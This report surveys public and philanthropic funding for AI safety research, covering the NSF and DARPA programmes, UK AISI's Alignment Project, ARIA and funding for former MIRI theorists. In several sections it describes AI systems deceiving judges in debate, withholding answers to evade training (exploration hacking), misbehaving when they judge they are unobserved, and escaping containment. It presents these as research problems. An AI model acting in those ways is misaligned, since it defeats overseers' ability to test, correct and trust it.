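Besides funding calls for proposals with its own donors' money, Open Philanthropy helped to start a US government programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF). In February 2023, NSF partnered with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to offer $20 million for research on "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems". The offer followed a year of negotiation, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*.

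Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to research projects, a quarter of the planned $20 million. The partners do not appear to have published a breakdown of the rest, but Good Ventures usually pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, so its name on the call probably refers to the same $5 million. In that case, NSF was to provide the other $15 million from public funds.

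### What NSF asked for

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the NSF's call for proposals, defined a learning-enabled system as one with machine-learning components, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. Developers had to ensure that such a system would not behave in undesirable ways once in use. Undesirable behaviour included obvious failures like crashes, but also reporting unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions and "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment.

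NSF started from the worry, shared by MIRI, that testing a machine-learning system on a fixed set of cases, as developers usually do, reveals little about how it will behave in other conditions. MIRI responded by looking for a theory of ideal reasoning, whereas NSF wanted methods that engineers could apply to state-of-the-art learning systems. Applicants had to state in plain English what it would mean for their whole system to be safe, and which assumptions about its environment this depended on. They also had to propose a way to establish how far the system met that standard, and then validate it through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

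If the system were a delivery robot, the researchers might require it to stay at least half a metre from every pedestrian, assuming that nobody moves faster than a sprinter. They could prove that its controller keeps this distance, measure how often it fails in simulated streets, or do both. NSF accepted mathematical proof as evidence, so theorists could apply, but their theory had to concern systems that learn. A proposal to extend logical induction would have had no system to test. The British government later set up a fund that was more open to such theory.

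NSF welcomed research on how to monitor systems for anomalies and reverse-engineer a model's internal logic. It ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly by improving accuracy on standard tasks. This rule made it harder for researchers to relabel their existing work as safety research, which Open Philanthropy had worried about since 2017. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Open Philanthropy had funded this research at university laboratories and would favour it again in its 2025 call.

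The programme offered foundation projects up to $800,000 over three years and synergy projects up to $1.5 million over four. NSF would return a synergy proposal unread if it did not include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

Open Philanthropy left the choice of projects to NSF. NSF's programme officers chose the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read anonymised reviews. Reviewers considered a project's intellectual merit and its benefits to society, as they do for every NSF grant, along with the quality of its safety and validation plans. There was no specific criterion for whether a project would reduce catastrophic risk.

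### The first 11 projects

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023. They totalled $10.9 million, or about $990,000 per project, compared with an average of roughly $600,000 per award in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. NSF described each project in a sentence or two, enough for a rough count by subject.

| Main subject | Projects | First-named universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 6 | Princeton, Pennsylvania (two), Illinois, Virginia, Nebraska |
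| Electric power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard, UCLA |
| General learning methods | 2 | Wisconsin, Michigan |
| Total | 11 | |

Verification, or checking that a system meets a precise specification, was central to two of these projects, at Nebraska and UCLA. The UCLA team studied systems that generate sequences, and one of its aims was to align AI with human values. None of the project descriptions mentions catastrophic risk. Harvard's project came closest, with a title about theory for the safety of generative AI in both the "near and long term".

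Nikolai Matni, who led one of the Pennsylvania robotics projects, described its approach in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). Before deployment, he and his colleague George Pappas would train a system on the widest range of conditions they could foresee, including the worst they expected. After deployment, the system would try to recognise situations outside its training, and balance staying safe against learning more about them. The researchers would then use the new data to improve the next version.

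Matni also wanted a theory of which data matter for safety. A four-legged robot learns little from hours of walking on flat ground, but one slip on a patch of oil could teach it a lot about avoiding another. He and Pappas planned to test their methods on such a robot in a search-and-rescue scenario with unpredictable terrain and weather.

The Nebraska team, working with Augusta University, wanted to measure safety as well as verify it. A yes-or-no check might show that a self-driving car could hit a cyclist under some conditions, but not whether this would happen once in ten trips or once in a million. According to the NSF abstract, the researchers would develop a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time when its components are uncertain. They would then build tools to check neural networks against statements in that language, and test the tools on small autonomous cars.

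A second round followed a deadline in January 2024, but NSF does not appear to have announced a total for it. One award from that round, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025), runs from October 2024 to September 2027. It funds work on combining systems that use a model of their environment with systems that learn directly from experience. The project draws on control theory, and Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis planned to evaluate their methods with robotic cars in a miniature city. It would have fitted easily into the first round, though one project is not enough to characterise the whole second round.

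### Why robotics did well

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that NSF's grantees attended, traces the programme to concern about control systems and robots, where the need for safety is especially obvious. The report describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and AI medical advice, because it depends on context. This account fits with Open Philanthropy's involvement, since NSF and its donors may have wanted the same programme for different reasons.

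The difference in definition probably affected who won grants. NSF asked applicants to define safety precisely and give rigorous evidence that a system met the definition. A roboticist can define safety as avoiding collisions, and control theorists have long experience proving such properties. Defining honesty precisely for a language model is much harder. Timing may also have mattered. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six months before the first deadline, so few professors had much experience studying systems like it.

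There may be few projects on language models because few applicants proposed them, not because reviewers turned them down. NSF did not publish the unsuccessful proposals.

All 11 projects fit Open Philanthropy's description of the grant as support for foundational research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. But Open Philanthropy made the grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, and most of the projects relate to those risks only indirectly. Matni's method for recognising unfamiliar situations might one day help with more general systems, but a proof that a car keeps its distance from pedestrians would do little to show whether a language model is deceiving its developers.

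If the two generative-AI projects received average awards, they account for roughly $2 million of the first round. If such projects received the same share of the full $20 million, they would get about $3.6 million, less than the $5 million Open Philanthropy contributed. Including the two projects on general learning methods would double that estimate to about $7.3 million. Open Philanthropy could have spent its money directly on research closer to its concerns, but a direct grant would not have brought in public money or involved NSF's reviewers and staff.

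The organisers of the workshop, held at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, tried to bring the programme's grantees and other safety researchers closer together. According to ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the workshop was also the programme's meeting for grantees, and one purpose was to broaden the programme's scope by discussing AI safety as the machine-learning community studied it. This was still necessary two years after the call, which suggests that the two groups had remained fairly separate.

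### What a government award is worth

A government award can help a professor's standing in ways a donor's grant may not. Colleagues in other fields know NSF and how it chooses what to fund, so they can respect an award without having an opinion on AI risk. Naira Hovakimyan, who led the Illinois project, called the award "very prestigious" in Tucker's article for her department. Hovakimyan already held a named professorship, so the recognition would matter more to a junior colleague facing a tenure review.

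The awards lasted three or four years, long enough to cover much of a doctorate. NSF also encouraged students and postdoctoral researchers to attend its annual meetings. A student could therefore join the field through an ordinary research group, without winning a fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

NSF set no special limit on indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration, while FLI had capped them at 15% in its 2015 competition. At a university that adds 50% to the direct cost of research, a $900,000 award includes $300,000 for indirect costs. Under a 15% cap, it would include about $117,000. NSF's terms leave less money for the researchers, but they give university administrators a reason to prefer these grants and help researchers apply.

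People outside universities gained little from the programme. NSF accepted proposals from US universities and colleges, and from nonprofits such as independent research laboratories and museums. A nonprofit doing AI safety research might have qualified, though every first-round award went to universities or their research institutes. Individuals could not apply on their own. An independent researcher could join a university's project as a paid consultant, but only if a professor had already planned a project that needed one. The programme would have been a poor fit for the theorists on MIRI's agent-foundations team, and its last deadline had passed five months before MIRI closed the team in June 2024.

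### AI Forge

NSF has since archived its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme and no longer accepts proposals under it. In the next joint federal effort on similar subjects, NSF worked with a different partner, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. NSF and DARPA launched it as AI Forge in June 2026, in collaboration with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

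DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, five of them on interpretability and five on control. DARPA and its partners drew them partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They justified the programme by arguing that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff, such as certifying a system that makes life-or-death decisions faster than people can supervise.

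Although the purpose is military, the challenges are closer to the concerns of alignment researchers than most of NSF's 2023 awards were. One concerns systems whose training objective fails to capture what people wanted and systems whose learned behaviour goes wrong in a new situation, which correspond roughly to failures of outer and inner alignment. DARPA also wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. Another challenge is to contain an AI agent whose goals may differ from its operator's. A third is to design evaluations that remain informative when a capable agent realises it is being tested.

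DARPA and NSF mention no philanthropic partner in AI Forge, so the programme does not appear to depend on a donor's contribution. Alignment researchers' ideas had by then reached a federal programme, but this is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's earlier grant was the reason, because AI companies helped to define the challenges and language models had become much more capable since the grant.

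DARPA's AI Forge programme is even more closely tied to universities than NSF's was. In June 2026 *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked each university for one response, approved by a senior administrator, describing what it could do. DARPA refused to consider submissions from individual professors. It expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses.

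A post on the LessWrong forum, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, shared the invitation with alignment researchers in the hope that their work would reach government and military systems, but the invitation was of little use to readers without a university position.

Riverside Research administers the competition. According to *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on a single challenge. A governing council picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including overheads. Applicants list computing outside the main cost estimate, which helps researchers who need to run large models. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, and anyone else needs approval to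 take part, which could seriously restrict university groups with many students from abroad.

One year is also short for theoretical work, and a project leader has to commit only 20% of their time. These terms suit a professor who already has a salary and a team, but they offer no long-term position to someone who wants to spend several years on a difficult problem.

The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners. For the second cycle, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges and a new fourth area, AI assurance. One of the nine is how to control AI systems that do research and development on their own. The new area includes the challenge of verifying scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise, which the first report had placed under interpretability. The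 forum is due to publish its next schedule on 23 October 2026.

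## British government funding for theoretical alignment research

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, was open to more kinds of applicant than the NSF programme. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. The fund also invited a good deal of mathematical research, including some agent foundations. Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was already funding mathematical work on safety guarantees.

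### How the Alignment Project chose and supported researchers

Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Recipients could also get computing, advice from UK AISI's alignment researchers and, for commercial ideas, investment from private funders. The launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), offered up to £5 million of computing.

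Researchers had six weeks to send an expression of interest. UK AISI judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. It then gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal before a separate panel assessed it. A month with a sponsor gives a theorist time for the kind of long discussion that MIRI thought in 2016 its reviewers needed.

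UK AISI paid monthly in arrears, once recipients had reported on their milestones, and would consider an advance only in exceptional circumstances. These terms were harder on independent researchers, who may have to live on savings while they wait, than on researchers whose university can cover their salary. Milestones are also awkward for theorists who do not yet know whether the theorem they are trying to prove is true.

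The Alignment Project's seven advisers were more varied than the four who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI. They included two cognitive scientists and two theoretical computer scientists, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser. In statements published by UK AISI, Lincoln and Goldwasser both endorsed the search for provable guarantees. Lincoln argued that proofs suit a problem whose solution must withstand "optimization pressure", meaning that a capable system would search for any gap in a safeguard.

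### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund began with just over £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. By that estimate, the new fund was larger than the biggest philanthropic donor's spending for a year, although the British money could be spread over several years.

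In February 2026, new backers added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the total to £27 million. UK AISI announced the first awards at the same time in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, roughly 7% of all applications and about 60% of the shortlist. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

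Official accounts differ on whether the coalition has awarded the whole £27 million. In February the government described the money as "available", and UK AISI gave the same figure for the coalition's total funding. By August the fund reported on its website that the first round had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects.

"Available" was accurate in February, when both bodies expected a second round that summer. The later claim could also be true. It implies an average of about £450,000 per project, well within the £1 million limit, and would mean that the first round had used up the original fund. But neither account gives the size of individual awards. Some of the money also did not pass through the British government. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that a Canadian programme was paying for two of its researchers' projects. There is therefore good evidence that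 the backers committed £27 million, but weaker evidence that they awarded that amount.

The Alignment Project's second round has not happened. In March 2026 UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said that applications should reopen in the summer. By mid-August UK AISI said, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist when the fund began, now leads Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times the Alignment Project's total.

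### The complexity theory of debate

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* groups its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography. A mathematician could go straight to the relevant field without first learning the vocabulary of alignment. UK AISI said it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrated.

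Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* applies their methods to scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding an AI system for good answers when people cannot easily tell which answers are good. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which gave the more truthful and useful information.

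Debate fails if a lie is easier to defend than the truth. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large program is secure and divides the claim into 100 smaller ones, one of which is false. The opponent may know that the program is insecure without knowing which smaller claim is false, and a judge who checks one at random has a 99% chance of missing it. UK AISI calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

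In a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, one system (the prover) breaks the claim into steps, and its opponent (the estimator) assigns each step a probability of being true. The estimator does not have to find the false step. If it gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The theorem that a correct claim can win this debate applies only to stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities barely change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the combined probability from 37% to about 90%. An honest prover needs a more stable argument, such as one based on several independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion.

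UK AISI's list also includes the problem of judging whether evidence is independent. If the 100 steps can depend on one another, the chance that all of them are true could be anywhere from zero to 99%. An AI system could mislead people by offering many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source.

Even a successful protocol would guarantee correct answers in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is 0.1%, a system that answers a million questions may get 1,000 wrong. Learning theory usually treats such errors as random, but a capable system might choose where to make them. The guarantee also assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy. The plan in Jacob Pfau's talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* therefore combines a proof that every equilibrium is honest with experiments showing that training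 has reached one.

### Learning theory, games and experiments

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training shapes a system and how a trained system can go wrong. One problem it covers concerns regret, the reward a learner loses because it does not know the best strategy from the start. If total regret after T steps grows like √T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero like 1/√T.

The guarantee that a learner's average regret will shrink fails when a mistake is irreversible. A learner that is locked out permanently after one wrong password cannot learn by trial and error, and may lose the same amount at every later step. UK AISI wanted an algorithm whose average regret still shrinks in an environment with such traps, even if none of the learner's hypotheses about that environment is true. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with the lack of a true hypothesis.

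Another problem is how to learn a goal that depends on facts the system never observes directly. People may care about biodiversity, for example, while an AI system receives only text and sensor readings. If the system cannot identify the true value of an action, it might still find upper and lower limits on that value. Suppose one plan is worth between 2 and 5 units and another between −1,000 and 8. The system could reject the second plan even though its exact value is unknown.

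UK AISI's agenda also included a section called "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations". In it, UK AISI asked for a theory of what an agent should believe, want and do, with proofs that hold after the agent learns or improves itself. It recommended the logical induction paper and cited Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on agents that are part of their environment, as well as Kosoy's work repeatedly. Unlike Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, the agenda did not set an especially high bar for the subject.

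UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* aims to find incentives that lead strategic AI agents to behave well. A method that relies on agents pursuing their own interests might still work as the agents become more capable, since they would pursue those interests more effectively. On the agenda's empirical side, researchers could propose work on AI control or tests of model behaviour. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for tests that remain useful when a model may be trying to deceive the people running them.

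### What some of the awards paid for

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Part of their project concerns "memory design", since developers can build an AI system to remember or to forget.

A simple example shows why memory could matter. Suppose an operator wipes a system's memory after every session and runs nine tests for each real task. If the tests look exactly like real tasks, the system should think there is a 90% chance that it is in a test. It can then expect to gain from misbehaving only if success is worth more than nine times what it loses by being caught. MIRI's decision theorists would ask what an ideal agent should do in this position. Bergemann and Morris approach such problems from the designer's side, asking which rules would produce good behaviour.

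The example fails if the system can recognise a test. ELLIS Institute (2026) reported that another grant would pay for five researchers to study models' test awareness full-time for two years.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying how training chooses between solutions. Many networks may fit the same data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had designed a physics-based alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. Ordinary training is like a ball that loses energy to friction and settles in a valley. Their method keeps the ball's total energy constant, and if its motion is sufficiently chaotic, they can calculate how likely it is to be in each region. If one kind of solution had three times the calculated probability of another, training should reach it about three times as often.

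Silverstein and Ganguli, at Stanford, will test whether an alternative to gradient descent works at a meaningful scale and whether they can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions, even when misaligned ones are simpler. MIRI had also looked for an alternative, but Silverstein and Ganguli would keep the neural network and change only the optimiser and part of the network's design.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received an award for a system called Scientist AI. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The researchers train the checker to behave as little like an agent as possible. The project draws on theory, but its purpose is to build a system.

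In its account of the round, UK AISI describes only these economics, physics and LawZero projects, and does not say how many of the 60 awards were mainly theoretical. None of the recipients named there, or by Amii and the ELLIS Institute, belonged to MIRI's former agent-foundations team, but they are too small a share of the awards to show that the fund supported no one from the field. Being cited in the agenda did not guarantee funding. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought money on the crowdfunding site Manifund to hire a third researcher and raised nothing.

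### How this theory differs from MIRI's

UK AISI's agenda returns to several of the problems that MIRI worked on, but in forms closer to machine learning.

| Problem | Agent foundations at MIRI | The Alignment Project's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a more capable system | An agent proves that its successor reasons soundly | A weaker verifier checks the claims of a stronger prover |
| Reasoning without a full proof | Prices for mathematical claims that no efficient trader can exploit | Heuristic arguments that a computer can check, for instance about rare failures |
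| An agent within its environment | Models of how to divide an agent from its surroundings | Guarantees for learning agents with limited computing power that their environment can modify |

UK AISI did not insist on practical algorithms. The proof that a suitable estimator exists for prover-estimator debate relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, and UK AISI thought this was probably unavoidable. For estimating rare failures, it said that even a "galactic algorithm", one useful only for impossibly large problems, would be great. Slowness alone would therefore not have disqualified the doubly exponential method in "Inductive Coherence".

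MIRI's theorems mostly concerned ideal reasoners, whereas UK AISI mostly wanted results about training methods, neural networks or learners with limited computing power. Even in agent foundations, UK AISI hoped for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware used for the largest models. Researchers can check whether the assumptions behind such results hold for a trained system, which gives funders a way to judge the theory besides asking other theorists.

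The more practical theory still depends on assumptions that MIRI's researchers had reason to question. Proofs about debate assume that the players try to win, but a trained system might have other goals. It could withhold its best answers so that training does not reinforce them, a problem called exploration hacking. UK AISI lists this problem as unsolved and asks for a protocol that provably prevents it. A theory of how training produces goals would also help, and UK AISI's agenda lists that question in the same section as agent foundations.

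### Company money in a public fund

Several of the Alignment Project's backers develop or sell AI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services supported it from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and would pay for roughly 12 projects at an average of £450,000.

OpenAI said its contribution would not affect how projects were chosen and would only let more vetted teams receive support, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing of the first round supports this, because UK AISI had published its agenda and closed applications about five months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. The money is therefore unlikely to have determined which subjects were eligible or who applied.

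The fund's rules offer less protection, because they allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore favour research that helps its products, or avoid projects that might embarrass it. It could also influence funding decisions without scoring applications, since UK AISI may want further contributions and already relies on priority access to leading models. This seems a greater danger for tests of a company's own systems than for theorems about debate. One argument for taking the money is that, without a shared fund, companies might spend it on projects they had chosen entirely by themselves.

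Like the corporate backers and advisers, Yoshua Bengio has an interest in the outcome. He sits on the advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of the awards. UK AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but its account of the round does not explain how it handled Bengio's connection to LawZero.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA funds ambitious research that it thinks is unlikely to succeed without its help. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. This is more than twice the amount committed to the Alignment Project.

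David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to use powerful AI without having to trust it. People would write a mathematical model of some part of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. An AI system would then propose a plan along with a proof that the plan met that safety standard, and a simpler program would check the proof. For an electricity grid, the proof might show that the chance of overloading any line in a year was below one in a million. The grid could still be unsafe despite a valid proof if the model left out a kind of storm that brings lines down.

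ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. Broadly, the first was for building tools to write models and check proofs, the second for developing the AI, and the third for applying both to practical problems. In April 2025, nine British teams were working on mathematical and computational methods in the third area, and Oxford researchers led two of the projects.

Later that year, ARIA dropped its original plan for the AI development and expanded the work on tools (*Safeguarded AI*). It had invited bids to run the development from early 2026 to the end of 2027 (*TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*). In November, ARIA (2025) said that AI might change society sooner than it had expected, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner. It turned to securing critical computer systems, where researchers could find out quickly whether their methods worked. An earlier DARPA programme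 had shown that formal verification could make software meaningfully more secure, and ARIA hoped that AI would make the process faster and cheaper.

MIRI had also cited a lack of time when it closed its theory team, but ARIA kept the mathematics and put it to a different use. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The next applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

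These changes favour specialists in formal verification over theorists of ideal agents. Ramana Kumar's work with MIRI on machine-checked proofs shows that one person can have both sets of skills, but a proposal about decision theory would be of little use to a programme that secures software. ARIA accepts applications at any time while its current call is open and reviews them every quarter. It expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in some quarters.

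## How researchers of each kind have earned a living

The theorists who left MIRI in June 2024 had drawn salaries from its general budget, which MIRI raised itself, so they had not needed to win their own grants. As independent researchers, they needed a funder, a new employer or enough small donors to live on.

### The theorists after MIRI

By August 2024, Demski was applying for grants and jobs and had opened an account on Patreon, a website where people pledge monthly payments to someone whose work they like. He did not expect Patreon to become his main income, though he would have preferred relying on it to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly as before. He planned to keep working on "tiling", the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it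 safe.

One of Demski's early supporters recalled that the highest donation tier had been $50 a month, or $600 a year. At that level, a $100,000 salary would take about 167 donors, before fees. Readers urged Demski to add much higher tiers. One suggested $10,000 a month, and somebody soon signed up for $500.

Demski also wanted to work more openly. Secret research at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the work considerably. Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to get jobs or grants, because employers and funders have less published work to judge.

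Supporters of the team tried to find it a new host organisation, but the researchers had not settled on a leader or a common agenda. An umbrella organisation that hosted individuals seemed the most likely arrangement in the short term. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively small amounts, and the researchers kept applying for funding separately.

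By 2026 AFFINE was concentrating on newcomers. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed a month-long seminar for about 35 people in a Czech country house, followed by grant-funded 11-month fellowships for about ten of them. The seminar would cost $179,520, or roughly $5,000 per person, and the whole programme up to $1,616,120. At that maximum, the fellowships would cost about $144,000 each.

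AFFINE could also run a minimal fellowship for about $60,000 more than the seminar. This would pay for very small stipends and rooms in a residence in Blackpool for perhaps three to seven people. One organiser admitted that the fellowship would probably miss many of the best applicants.

A private funder had covered the seminar by February 2026, but nobody had yet funded the fellowship. Thirty fellows attended the seminar that spring, and their mentors included Demski and Richard Ngo. About a month later, AFFINE was raising money to prepare a second seminar for the following January, and said it still hoped to start a longer fellowship. The grant it sought would pay three organisers the minimum wage for two months. Two of the organisers came from Orthogonal, another small agent-foundations group.

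Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, had warned that some of the seminar's value might be wasted without a longer programme to follow it. He thought people need several years to learn how to approach the problem, with little feedback along the way, and recommended funding at least the minimal fellowship. He was not optimistic about the research, guessing that alignment is too hard for humans to solve any time soon.

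It is harder to find out who was paying the established theorists. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Alex Altair among the people working on agent foundations, but names no funder for that work or for tiling. This does not mean that nobody was paying, since the review also names no funder for the Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks, although Open Philanthropy had given that organisation general support in 2022.

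Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is better documented. It aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AI systems. Arb lists its funders as SFF, ARIA, UK AISI and Coefficient Giving, but gives no amounts or dates. Kosoy's failed appeal for money to hire a third researcher suggests that funding was limited. Still, this was the part of agent foundations closest to machine-learning theory, and it had attracted public money from ARIA and UK AISI as well as support from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder.

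Some theorists worked in or near universities. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the ten recent outputs that Arb lists under agent foundations. One of his co-authors was Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI. A doctoral student or professor can draw an academic salary while studying ideal agents if their department accepts the topic.

### How much money each funder had

The theorists hoped for money mainly from the smaller funders. The table gives rough estimates from August 2026, based mostly on public information, of what each funder spent on AI safety. The estimates cover all AI safety work, including policy, so they do not show how much went to research of either kind. They may also count some money twice, because some of these funders give to or through one another.

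| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| LTFF | $3 million | — |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
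| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

SFF, Manifund and LTFF together gave $44 million in 2025, about 11% as much as Coefficient Giving. A theorist whom Coefficient Giving turned down could apply to these three funders, but their money had to cover the whole field.

The gap was likely to widen in 2026. SFF, Manifund and the new Lightcone Commons fund expected to give about $56 million, less than 6% of the forecast for Coefficient Giving. Including LTFF at its 2025 level would change that share little.

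Much of the other new money was also not aimed at independent theorists. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists the safety of AI models among its interests, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is interested in cooperation between advanced AI systems, a subject that can include theoretical work.

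The size of a grant also affects who can use it. Coefficient Giving published 226 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, and found most of them through its own research rather than applications. SFF made 89 grants, averaging roughly $390,000. Grants this large suit an organisation with staff and accounts, which the former MIRI theorists did not have.

Manifund's 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, or about three months' pay at a salary of $100,000 a year. Manifund can decide within days, and its regrantors choose independently, so a theorist needs to convince only one of them. LTFF offers grants of $5,000 to $200,000, and part of its purpose is to support independent researchers. But LTFF was reorganising in 2026 and warned that money might arrive late, which is a serious problem for someone with no other income.

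SFF's priorities had also changed. By 2026, Tallinn's priorities included certifying data centres, limiting the speed of AI development, liability laws and ways to switch systems off. He also wanted to encourage good uses of AI and safety specifications for it. They did not exclude agent foundations, and SFF had supported Kosoy's agenda, but theorists were competing with policy groups for a budget that was not expected to grow.

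Lightcone Commons was the most promising new source of funding for them. Oliver Habryka announced it in 2026, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others. It evaluates applicants by the same process as SFF, but aims to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year, so that a researcher who misses one can apply again within months. The first round closed in August, with recommendations due on 23 October 2026.

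### How many people work on each agenda

Two surveys counted the people in technical AI safety in 2025. One of them, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, lists 70 organisations, 67 of them still active in September 2025, and assigns each to a single category. The author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each one had.

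| Category | Estimated full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Other theory (Alignment Research Center) | 4 | 1% |
| All others | 69 | 11% |
| Total | 624 | |

The total is the sum of the individual entries and is slightly higher than the 620 the author reported. It counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

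Of the eight people in agent foundations, five worked at Dovetail Research (which Altair runs), two at CORAL (which pursues Kosoy's agenda), and one at Orthogonal. The list also includes ten people at MIRI until 2024. By these figures, MIRI had provided more than half of the field's jobs.

Several readers thought the list undercounted the field. One pointed out that many academics work on safety at institutions that do not describe themselves as safety organisations, and that the list left out several Chinese groups. A researcher at CHAI estimated that the centre had about 18 technical staff, while the list gives it 10. The list also overcounted in places, because some listed organisations mainly run training programmes or offices, and not all their staff do research.

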